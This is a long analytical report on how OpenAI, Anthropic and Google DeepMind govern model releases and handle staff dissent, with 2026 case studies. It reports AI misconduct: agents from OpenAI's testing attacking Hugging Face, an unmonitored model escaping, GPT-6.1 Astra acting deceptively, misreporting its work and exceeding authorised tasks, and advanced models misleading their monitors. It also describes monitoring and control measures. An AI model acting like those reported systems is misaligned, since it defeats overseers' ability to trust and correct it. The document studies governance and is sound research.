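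OpenAI distinguishes two levels of danger. A model at the High level could make existing kinds of attack much easier, so it needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level could make a new kind of attack possible, so it needs safeguards during development. Staff describe the safeguards in a second document, the Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could happen, what would prevent each one, and how much risk remains. The advisory group can then ask for more evidence or recommend release, a more limited release, or stronger safeguards.

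OpenAI puts the burden of proof for the first of these judgements on the people who think a model is harmless. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for Californian and European law, explains that the company has treated some models as over a threshold because it could not rule out that they were. It is less clear who bears the burden for the second judgement. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but the framework attaches no number to that phrase. Two members of the group could agree that a release has a 1 in 500 chance of causing severe harm and still disagree about whether that is low enough.

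The group is also supposed to keep its recommendations as targeted and undisruptive as it can while reducing the risk. This is sensible when choosing between two safeguards that work equally well. But it also means the advisers must consider the company's convenience before giving their advice, even though the chief executive will consider it anyway.

The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI dispersed its preparedness team and gave biological and cyber risks to separate senior staff in other teams. No single team now has an overview of the risks. The Safety Advisory Group still provides one for the company, but it depends on what the separate teams send it.

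In the same month OpenAI placed its safety department under Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety. According to *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, the chief research officer Mark Chen argued that this would give safety engineers a say much earlier, when the company designs a model and plans its launch. He may be right, since an early objection is easier to act on. But safety staff now report to somebody who is also responsible for research progress. Google's launch engineers faced the same conflict between speed and safety.

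Anthropic's staff write Risk Reports covering all the models the company has deployed. The reports appear every three to six months, so they do not always coincide with releases. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) mentions separate updates on the risks of individual models between reports.

The same log shows how much the testing depends on judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming difficult and needed assessments "more subjective than we would like". When tests can no longer settle a question, the company relies more on what individual researchers think, so it matters more if one of them keeps quiet.

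### The decision and the power to overrule

OpenAI's chief executive, or the person he designates, makes every final decision under the framework, including whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. He can reject the recommendation of the advisory group, which has no blocking power. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster", so he can also decide without its participation.

Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms that leadership may renew. If members disagree, the chair decides what the group recommends. A member who thinks a release is too dangerous must therefore persuade the chair, who must persuade the chief executive, who will later decide whether both of them keep their places. I know of no evidence that OpenAI has removed anyone from the group for objecting, but a member could reasonably consider the risk of removal when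 deciding how firmly to object. Outsiders can't easily check whether anyone has been removed. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, an April 2025 article, noted that the framework did not name the members.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees release decisions and can demand any report it needs. The full board can reverse a decision or order a different course. In September 2024 the company announced that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had left the committee and that Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair it.

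The committee has to know there is something to ask about, however. The framework gives it "visibility into processes", which is weaker than notice of each disagreement. OpenAI promises to document the advisory group's reasoning and to publish its own reasoning for major releases, but neither promise requires the chief executive to tell the committee before a release that he has gone against the group's advice. Senior NASA officials could have stopped the Challenger launch the night before, but they didn't have the information they needed.

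Anthropic gives outsiders more of a right to information. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of carrying out the policy, decided on releases together. If they chose to go ahead, they had to share the decision and the reports behind it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before acting. The Trust is a group with no financial stake in Anthropic that chooses some of its directors.

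Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the new version as giving senior executives, the board and the Trust "veto points" over big advances in capability. An April update gave the Trust regular briefings, the right to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and the power to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewer. The approval power is valuable because Anthropic could otherwise choose a lenient reviewer.

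thezvi doubts that any of this binds the company much, since Anthropic can change the document whenever it likes. It certainly changes it often: it issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some of the changes strengthened outside oversight and others only clarified wording. But an employee who wants to hold a decision to the rules has to keep up with which rules apply.

Google DeepMind's arrangement is harder to describe. The February 2025 version of its framework listed three bodies, joined by "and/or", that might approve the response to a dangerous model: the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. The September 2025 version allowed the release of a model that had reached a dangerous level only if a suitable governance body accepted the safety case.

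Outside reviewers have complained that it is unclear which body at Google decides on a release. The complaint is fair, because an employee with a concern needs to know whom to persuade. It is also hard to establish after an accident who made the decision, as Valukas found with the committees at General Motors. Google could reply that different products need different councils and that its staff know which one applies, but in that case it could easily publish a list of the councils and the products each one covers.

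When METR compared the first few frameworks, the developers had said only that they intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties. OpenAI and Anthropic have since gone well beyond that. At both companies, though, starting a review independently of management depends on directors or trustees who have other jobs and hear about most problems from management.

### Approval for internal use

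A company may use a model for months before the public sees it. The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 came from OpenAI's own testing, so a check at public release would have come too late. Constantin reports that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

OpenAI's 2025 framework already included some rules about internal use. It covered important agents that only OpenAI staff would use, and it required safeguards against a model acting on its own before large-scale internal use of any model at the High level for cyberattacks. These rules applied only once somebody recognised how capable a model was, so an underestimate could prevent them from applying.

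OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes a stricter system with three stages. In the research stage, the company trains and tests the model in isolation, with no live internet access during frontier training. In internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work, and in external deployment, it becomes available to customers. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

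Once a model is deployed internally, employees can give it access to the internet, the company's code and its internal messages, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the announcement. OpenAI now monitors every internal deployment in which a model can use tools. It has also built a "control room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

OpenAI says its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee. The word "may" lets the company skip the group. Some discretion is reasonable, because having to review every small experiment would overwhelm the group, but somebody must then judge which models are dangerous enough to refer, and that kind of judgement was wrong before the Hugging Face attack.

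OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* requires the company to document why it accepts a model's remaining risk, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification might no longer hold. Staff who later see one of those conditions can point to the company's own record of it. The framework covers internal use in only some cases, mainly where a model might get around human oversight.

Anthropic also reviews models before deploying them internally, according to its *Risk Report* (August 2026). Google DeepMind's 2025 framework extended its safety-case reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

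An internal gate also makes it easier for people with doubts to justify a delay. As with launch dates, the more disruptive a delay would be, the stronger the evidence needed to justify it. At the internal stage the company has usually promised nothing to customers, so weaker evidence is enough. A delay still holds up colleagues who are waiting to use the model or continue training it. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Glaese telling reporters that people could not proceed with their workloads for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements. That rule is firm, but it also means that anyone who reports a gap knows whose work will stop.

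### Safety cases

Developers using a test-based gate check whether a model has failed any of their tests. A safety case requires the developer to argue in writing that the model is safe enough, so a gap in the evidence counts against release. The aviation and nuclear power industries have long used safety cases.

Anthropic's August 2026 report makes such an argument for an AI model. Its section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, rests on eight claims. Claim 3 is that severe, undetected misalignment affecting the model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Claim 6 is that if it did exist, the company's precautions would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe.

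A catastrophe requires both the hidden fault and the failure of the precautions, so its chance depends on both claims. Suppose, with invented figures, that "very unlikely" means a 2% chance of the hidden fault and "somewhat likely" means a 60% chance that the precautions work. The chance of a catastrophe is then 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.8%. But a model that had hidden its aims from every test might also be unusually good at getting round the precautions. If the precautions failed against such a model 90% of the time, the chance would be 1.8%, more than twice as high, even though each original claim still looked reasonable on its own.

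Claim 7 is that the company has thought of the important ways things could go wrong. No test can fully support it, and the other claims are worth little if it is false. The report also includes a section on its own limitations and Claude's review of the assessment. Claude, Anthropic's model, is an odd choice of reviewer because the question is whether such models are trustworthy, but it might still catch errors of reasoning.

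A safety case could help the invented tester raise her feeling that something is off, which an ordinary review gives her no way to do when no test has failed. She can attach it to a claim, such as that the model behaves consistently when nobody appears to be testing it, and the author then has to show why that claim still holds. But the author wants the argument to succeed, and may look harder for support than for problems. Reviewers could also find it harder to contradict a long, confidently written document than to point to a bad score.

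OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases on 29 September 2026. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three parts: training the model to behave as intended, containing it, and monitoring it. Several of the proposals concern the reliability of evidence:

- Developers should measure whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which this blocks further progress.
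- The software that grades a model should not see its step-by-step reasoning. Otherwise the model may learn to make the reasoning look good.
- Developers should store records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter.
- A monitoring system should alert a person on duty and automatically pause a dangerous run.

The last proposal removes a human decision of the kind this report examines, so nobody needs courage to stop the run, though somebody may still need it to prevent a restart.

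These guidelines apply to *reinforcement learning*, a training stage that rewards a model for good results. They do not cover internal or external deployment, so they do not specify who may approve a release. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that its own can't yet match the rigour of those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody predicted. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi thought full implementation would put the company far ahead of current practice, but was not sure even that would be enough.

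### The pledge to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training a model that reached a dangerous threshold unless it had adequate safeguards. One executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that under the new policy Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one.

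The reasoning is about *marginal risk*, the extra danger one more release creates. If criminals can already get the same help from a rival's model, a more careful company that withholds its own may prevent very little harm and lose its influence.

OpenAI has had a narrower rule of this kind since 2025. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but only if it rigorously confirms the facts, announces the change, judges that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and stays more protective than the rival. The last condition allows standards to fall a long way. Suppose three developers block 99%, 95% and 90% of dangerous requests. The first could drop to 91% and still be more protective than the third. If the third then slipped to 80%, the other two could drop to 81%. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and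 OpenAI assesses that risk itself.

A firm pledge helps an employee who wants to object, because she can point to the threshold and the promise without having to argue that stopping is wise. Detert and Edmondson's work on unspoken rules suggests that people feel freer to speak when they have something solid to cite. Without the pledge, she has to argue about competitors' behaviour, which executives know more about than she does.

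A reasonable argument for the change at Anthropic is that a rule with milder consequences may get more honest tests. If a finding that a model has crossed the line would automatically halt the company, everyone involved has a strong motive to find that it hasn't. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change, thinks specific commitments were a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. thezvi credits the company with admitting openly that it would not keep its promise, but maintains that people, including employees, had relied on it and that breaking it makes later promises harder to believe.

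Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. It did so on 30 November, when it paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Executives can therefore pause without a pledge, but the pledge had given people other than executives a way to insist on a pause.

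On the same day, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits, each of which developers would cross only after showing that their safeguards were sufficient. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first limit would concern how reliably a developer can monitor a model's behaviour. One proposed measure of progress is perplexity, which reflects how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its own pause in September. Common limits would weaken the argument that a rival will go ahead anyway and would give the objector back her firm rule, provided that someone other than the developers checked whether they had met it.

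### What a dissenting employee can do

Any OpenAI employee can use the company's Raising Concerns Policy to report a possible violation of the framework or a concern about how the company is carrying it out. OpenAI promises to track and investigate these reports. Employees can also ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, within limits for very sensitive material. This is one of the framework's better features, because an employee who has read the recommendation can tell whether the release followed it and may discover that the group never heard about her concern.

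Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting service. AIWI, which published a summary of the rules, notes that they are not a complete whistleblowing policy, because separate documents cover other kinds of misconduct. Under the 2025 policy, reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, but could go to the board if they concerned him. In March 2026 Anthropic published an update that added more channels and a way to inquire informally about a possible violation, which suits staff who are unsure whether they have a case.

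The lapses Anthropic has published suggest that such a system most easily finds departures from written procedure. In an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, the company reported that it had completed one set of tests three days late, left basic techniques out of some tests, and departed from the letter of the rules in two other ways. It judged the risk minimal in each case. These admissions are useful, but a careful reader can spot such lapses by comparing the rules with what happened. An employee who thinks that the company has followed every rule and is about to do something foolish cannot demonstrate the problem that way.

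Google DeepMind's staff can use the general channels in Google's code of conduct. At all three companies a report leads to an inquiry, which can easily take longer than the time left before a launch. The advisory group or the chief executive may therefore not see the concern in time for it to change the decision.

Under Microsoft's 2025 framework, the executives in charge of its AI governance programme, or their delegates, make the final release decision based on a written recommendation, and employees can raise concerns anonymously. Meta's 2025 framework fixed more of the outcome in advance. The company would not release a model it rated high-risk, and would stop developing one it rated critical, unless it could reduce the risk. xAI lets staff report noncompliance with its framework anonymously, but it scored poorly on the Future of Life Institute's whistleblowing measures, so an anonymous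 channel does not guarantee the other protections that would make people willing to use it.

### Independent ratings of the rules

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index for summer 2026 recommends that OpenAI remove leadership's power to overrule its Safety Advisory Group. In the 2025 editions, a panel of outside experts read the evidence on each company and gave it a letter grade in each of six areas, and the institute averaged the grades. This method lets experts weigh things a checklist would miss, but two panels could grade the same company differently.

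In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues published a more mechanical assessment, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and how they govern that process. The governance criteria include a company's risk culture and whether staff can speak up.

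The companies' frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A framework that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. The most common omissions included a numerical limit on acceptable risk and a clear threshold for pausing development.

The chief executive can overrule the advisory group more easily when the framework sets no numerical limit on risk. If the limit were 1 in 1,000 and the group estimated the risk at 1 in 500, a release would clearly exceed it. Without a limit, the chief executive can accept the group's estimate and still decide that the risk is low enough. Nobody can show that this decision departs from the framework, so an employee who reports a violation will probably lose the argument.

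Ratings of this kind measure what companies have written down. A company where people argue openly could score badly because no framework describes the habit, and one with excellent rules could have staff who are afraid to speak up. The scores are better for finding missing rules than for predicting whether anyone will raise a concern. To predict that, I would trust an anonymous survey of the reviewers more than any of the 65 criteria.

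### The case for leaving the decision with executives

The Future of Life Institute's recommendation would let the advisory group block the chief executive, but there are serious objections to this. Somebody has to be answerable for a release, and a committee veto would spread that responsibility among the members. The group knows about catastrophic risk, but it has no special knowledge of how a delay would affect hospitals or security teams that need the model for defence. It could also block a release without voting against it by asking for one more study, which is the "filibuster" that OpenAI's rule forbids. In an emergency, the company may also need to act within minutes.

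A group with a veto would also have its own bias, because people would blame it for a disaster it had allowed but hardly notice a good product it had stopped. Suppose a faulty release would cause a total loss of 100 units, 20 of them to the company, and a delay would cause a loss of 5. The earlier rule, which divides the loss from delay by the loss from a faulty release, then gives each decider a different threshold.

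| Decider | Cost of delay counted | Loss from a faulty release counted | Holds back if the chance of a fault exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who counts everybody's losses | 5 | 100 | 5% |
| An executive who counts only the company's losses | 5 | 20 | 25% |
| A reviewer who hardly notices the cost of delay | 1 | 100 | 1% |

The reviewer wrongly blocks the model if the chance of a fault is 3%, and the executive wrongly releases it if the chance is 10%. The figures are invented, but the direction of each error seems realistic. Which error matters more depends on the harm. For an ordinary product, too many delays may well be worse. But the frameworks deal with harm to thousands of people. The total loss would be enormous and the company would bear a comparatively small share of it, so the executive's threshold would be more dangerous to rely on.

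A veto might also be less effective than expected if the chief executive appoints the group, because he would have a stronger reason to choose people who rarely want to stop a launch. Members who often object may last longer in a group that can only advise. Changing who appoints the group, for instance by letting the board's committee do it, could therefore matter as much as changing its powers.

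The arguments for executive control support letting one person decide, but not letting that person decide unobserved. Under Microsoft's 2012 procedure, senior executives could overrule a security adviser only after receiving a joint written report. OpenAI could keep its chief executive's power but require him, before any release the advisory group has opposed, to send the board's committee his reasons and the group's objections in its own words. This would take him a few hours, and the committee would learn about the disagreement while it could still reverse the decision.

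## How AI release decisions have gone in practice

AI companies do sometimes stop a release. In 2026 OpenAI delayed one model and cancelled another, and Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. In both of OpenAI's cases, though, staff could cite test results. Outsiders know much less about how companies handle doubts that aren't supported by measurements.

### GPT-4o's week of testing

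GPT-4o, which OpenAI's leaders wanted to launch in May 2024, was the company's first big chance to apply the testing process in its new Preparedness Framework. Some members of the safety team felt pressure to rush the tests to meet the launch date, according to a Washington Post report also carried by the Sun Journal. OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before the tests had begun. Testers then fitted the evaluations into a single week, despite complaints from employees. "We basically failed at the process," said one of the Post's three anonymous sources.

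A party invitation is weak evidence, since any company has to plan a launch in advance. The employees also expected GPT-4o to pass its tests. They objected to how OpenAI tested the model, and nothing in the report shows that the model was unsafe.

OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though she acknowledged the launch had been stressful. She said OpenAI had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work, and would allow more time in future. A member of the team that ran the tests thought a week had been enough, but called the timing "squeezed" and said the team had agreed afterwards not to do it again.

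He also described a fallback plan, which he had agreed in April with company leaders including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was a good safeguard because it justified holding back the newer version at a lower chance of a fault. By the earlier rule, if a company would lose 10 units by missing the launch date and 20 by releasing a faulty product, it should hold the product back only when the chance of a fault exceeds 50%. If it can keep the date by launching a slightly worse version, at a loss of perhaps 2 units, the threshold falls to 10%.

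However, a low threshold is useful only if somebody has time to find the fault and think about it. The team warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results.

Two former employees supported the general complaint under their own names. Jan Leike, who resigned days after the launch, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders said he had noticed a pattern of safety work being rushed to meet shipping dates. He had left in February, so he was presumably describing earlier products.

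### The staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could fully replace an entry-level researcher at the company. The model did so well on most of the automated tests for this that they no longer helped to rule out that possibility. According to the model's system card, a published account of its testing, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

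The survey asked whether the model, given three months of improvements to the tools around it, would more likely than not be able to replace such a researcher. Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted those last five people and reports that each had either been thinking of a different threshold or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It gave the final result as 0 of 16.

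The zero was slightly wrong because one of the five people never directly answered the question, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), an outside assessment that drew on internal material from Anthropic. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR expected Anthropic to correct its risk report.

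Anthropic contacted the five because several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. But it does not report checking the other eleven for the opposite inconsistency, such as calling replacement unlikely while also saying that the model had multiplied their output. Staff estimates of how much more productive the model made them ranged from 30% to 700%.

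Checking only one side's answers biases a survey even if everyone is honest. Suppose a company asks 100 employees a question of this kind. After careful thought, 30 would answer yes and 70 no, but one in five misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. The first count is 38 yes answers, 24 intended and 14 mistaken. Anyone the company contacts again gives their considered answer.

| Whom the company asks again | Yes answers it reports |
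|---|---|
| Nobody | 38 |
| Only those who said yes | 24 |
| Only those who said no | 44 |
| Everyone | 30 |

Asking only the people who said yes corrects the 14 mistaken yes answers but leaves six people wrongly counted as no. In this example, the result is a little closer to the truth than the first count. But this method can only undercount, and any pressure would make the undercount worse. If a quarter of the 24 sincere people backed down when a colleague questioned them, the count would fall to 18.

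METR thought the follow-up could have biased the answers in this way, because employees may feel more pressure in a conversation than in a questionnaire. It saw no sign of strong pressure, but had received only summaries of the exchanges. It was more worried about the answer options. The lowest was "unlikely", defined as below 50%, so an employee who saw a 45% chance would have given the same answer as one who saw almost none. The wording may also have suggested which answer the company expected, since the most important question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

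The survey probably did not change the release decision. A model over the threshold would have needed security measures that Opus 4.6 already had, and a written report arguing that Anthropic had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own aims. Anthropic chose to write such a report anyway. It also expected a model over the threshold to receive many yes answers across most fields of work, so it could have published the original eleven-to-five split and still defended its conclusion.

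METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of its own tests and the model's months in public use. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. METR began its review in March, after the release. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, also accepted the release but wrote that the system for making such decisions "has broken down", though he thought every other company's system was worse.

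Inside Anthropic, a separate team criticised the findings before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. The public can't tell whether those two saw the split or only the zero. The system card gives the zero in its conclusions near the front and the split more than 170 pages later. Doubts can weaken in this way as findings are passed to senior decision-makers, even if nobody deletes them.

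Anthropic also acknowledges that its staff used Opus 4.6 itself to debug the tests and analyse the results "under time pressure". It warns that teams that work this way may accept code changes they do not fully understand. Anthropic considered the risk small for this model, but testing was evidently still done under the kind of time pressure that OpenAI's testers complained about in 2024.

### GPT-6 Astra, delayed and released

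On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's rules put the burden of proof on those who thought the model lacked these abilities, so the company took these steps without proof that the model had them.

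Critics had recently faulted OpenAI for being too slow to reach such a conclusion. Two weeks earlier, Fortune (2026) had quoted safety experts who thought the models that attacked Hugging Face in July might already belong in a category for which OpenAI's own policy required it to pause their development. OpenAI had placed one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, in the lower "High" category, according to a statement that SecurityBrief Asia quotes.

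By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, one of the two ways a model can meet this threshold is by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning.

The threshold calls for safeguards but does not forbid release, and OpenAI attached conditions to the release. A group of testers would get the most advanced hacking functions first, and a wider group working on defence would get them later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the additional safety work was meant to stop both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, describes the company's protections against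 harmful cyber activity as significantly stronger.

Testing thus confirmed the fear that had delayed the model, and OpenAI released it anyway. The release did not necessarily contradict the delay, because a delay can give engineers time to build safeguards as well as to test for danger. But 27 days is a short time to confirm a new level of danger and build protection against it, and OpenAI judged that the protection was sufficient. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models whose behaviour the company had failed to anticipate in July.

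### GPT-6.1 Astra, cancelled

Less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI shelved its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous version, and that the model sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the task users had authorised without checking first. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model tried to use external tools even when this could be unsafe.

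Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for telling users what work it had done. It had improved in other ways and gave up less often when a task became hard. Jain described decisions of this kind as a trade-off. The good and bad results may have had a common cause, since a model that gives up less often has more occasions to exceed its authority.

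According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. The reports do not identify the evaluations.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Its ability to carry out cyberattacks | Its tendency to exceed instructions and misreport its actions |
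| Standard | A written threshold | A "bar" that the press reports do not define |
| Outcome | Release after 27 days, with limits on access | No release |

The difference in outcome makes some sense, because a company can control a dangerous ability partly by restricting who may use it, but a model that misleads its users does so whoever they are. Cancelling the second model was also a smaller loss for OpenAI than cancelling the first would have been, since customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra. As with the fallback plan for GPT-4o, having an acceptable alternative made it easier to decide against a release.

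After the sycophantic update of April 2025, OpenAI promised to treat deception and reliability as possible reasons to block a release. Its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with that promise. The researchers had evaluation results, however, so the decision does not show that a tester's unsupported impression would now be enough to block a release. The timing also helped the researchers, because OpenAI's agents had attacked another company in July and OpenAI had just paused some training, so another misbehaving model would have been unusually embarrassing.

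The press reports also do not reveal who made the decision. OpenAI's written rules give it to the chief executive or someone he designates, but Jain's remarks do not establish whether that happened, what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, or whether anyone senior wanted to launch. The case would be good evidence of safety staff's power if they prevailed over an executive who wanted to launch, but it reveals little about how OpenAI handles dissent if everyone agreed once the scores came in.

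Jain also said that the bar is particularly high for models released to users. It could therefore be lower for models that only the company's own staff use.

### Staff speak out

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He worked on pretraining, the stage when a model acquires most of its basic knowledge. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* quotes him accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". About 100 million people saw his posts, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

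Coxon objected to the companies' overall direction rather than to one product, so his resignation is indirect evidence about release decisions. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood the danger but believed that someone less careful would get there first. The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* reports that he called this a "hubristic gamble" and thought the decision should not be left to a company's internal chats.

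Some of his colleagues were pleased. "Jacob took the group chat public," an Anthropic employee wrote to co-workers, according to a New York Times article that The Irish Times republished. Another wrote that it was "what we've all been saying". These employees had been frank with each other, like the people in Milliken and colleagues' interviews who knew from private remarks that co-workers shared their unease. But the Anthropic employees may not have raised their concerns with anyone who had the power to act.

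In this case, the people in charge seem to have known about the safety concerns already. Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers expressed fear in private but chose sensible-sounding words for the press. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and said that the company had no plan yet. Four days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. If the executives share the fear, hearing more about it will tell them nothing new, and the disagreement is over what to do. Their reasons to hesitate included planned stock market flotations, competition from China and a worry that an agreement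 to slow down might break antitrust law.

Others seem to have found it easier to speak out after Coxon did. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind also voiced their worries publicly. Unlike Coxon, they still had jobs they could lose. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which campaigns for regulation, said people had previously been afraid of seeming "too alarmist, too extreme".

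That week, Pamela Mishkin, who used to work at OpenAI, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. The group aims to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Acting together would spread the risk of objecting across many people.

The fullest account of doubts about particular models came on 24 November, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told Axios that many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some employees wanted the companies to keep such models for internal use, and others wanted no new ones trained at all.

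According to these sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or give misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. If so, a good test result is weaker evidence of safety.

Employees also told Axios that they feared executives would choose profits over safety. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* notes that the Axios article names none of these employees and includes no executive's response to the claim. The fear is a prediction and does not describe a particular release that executives forced through. Even if mistaken, it could discourage people from raising further doubts.

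An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. The spokesperson added, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that researchers gave a similar warning.

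Six days later Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. The pause is evidence against the prediction that executives would put profits first, at least at one company. But Anthropic may have been responding to the pressure, in which case the employees were right to think that executives needed it.

### What outsiders don't see

Outsiders learn about internal doubts mainly when someone leaks them or a company announces a delay. They rarely hear about doubts that engineers quietly resolved, and almost never about doubts that nobody voiced. The known cases are therefore an unrepresentative sample, and collecting more of them would not by itself correct the bias.

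Take two invented companies, each of whose reviewers have 100 serious doubts in a year.

| What happens to the doubt | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody voices it | 10 | 75 |
| Someone voices it and engineers resolve it | 70 | 5 |
| Someone voices it and managers overrule it | 15 | 15 |
| Someone voices it and managers delay the release | 5 | 5 |

If each company announces all its delays and one in five overruled doubts leaks, the public hears of eight cases at each company: five in which managers listened and three in which they overruled the doubt. The two companies look identical to the public, although Company A acted on 75 doubts and Company B on only 10.

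The number of leaks can also mislead people about whether a company is improving. A company that frightens its staff into silence will have fewer leaks and may look safer. The surge of public warnings in autumn 2026 could mean that researchers had become more worried, less afraid of saying so, or both. Leahy's description of a "dam break" fits the second explanation, while the attack on Hugging Face gave people good reason to be more worried.

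Each kind of source also has its own slant. People who leak are usually unhappy with a decision and may not know everything the decision-maker knew. Companies choose which delays to announce and how to explain them, and a delay for safety reasons sounds better than one caused by an unfinished product. The Opus 4.6 survey is unusual because it is neither a leak nor an announced delay. Outsiders can criticise it in detail because Anthropic published the first answers along with the final count, and then told METR about the employee who had never given a direct answer.

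## Methods for drawing out and recording dissent

An anonymous form may help a tester who is afraid to object, but it does little for a reviewer who assumes that a colleague has already raised the problem. A company therefore needs different methods for different causes of silence. The evidence for these methods is uneven, and most of it comes from settings other than product releases.

### Secret polls and anonymous reports

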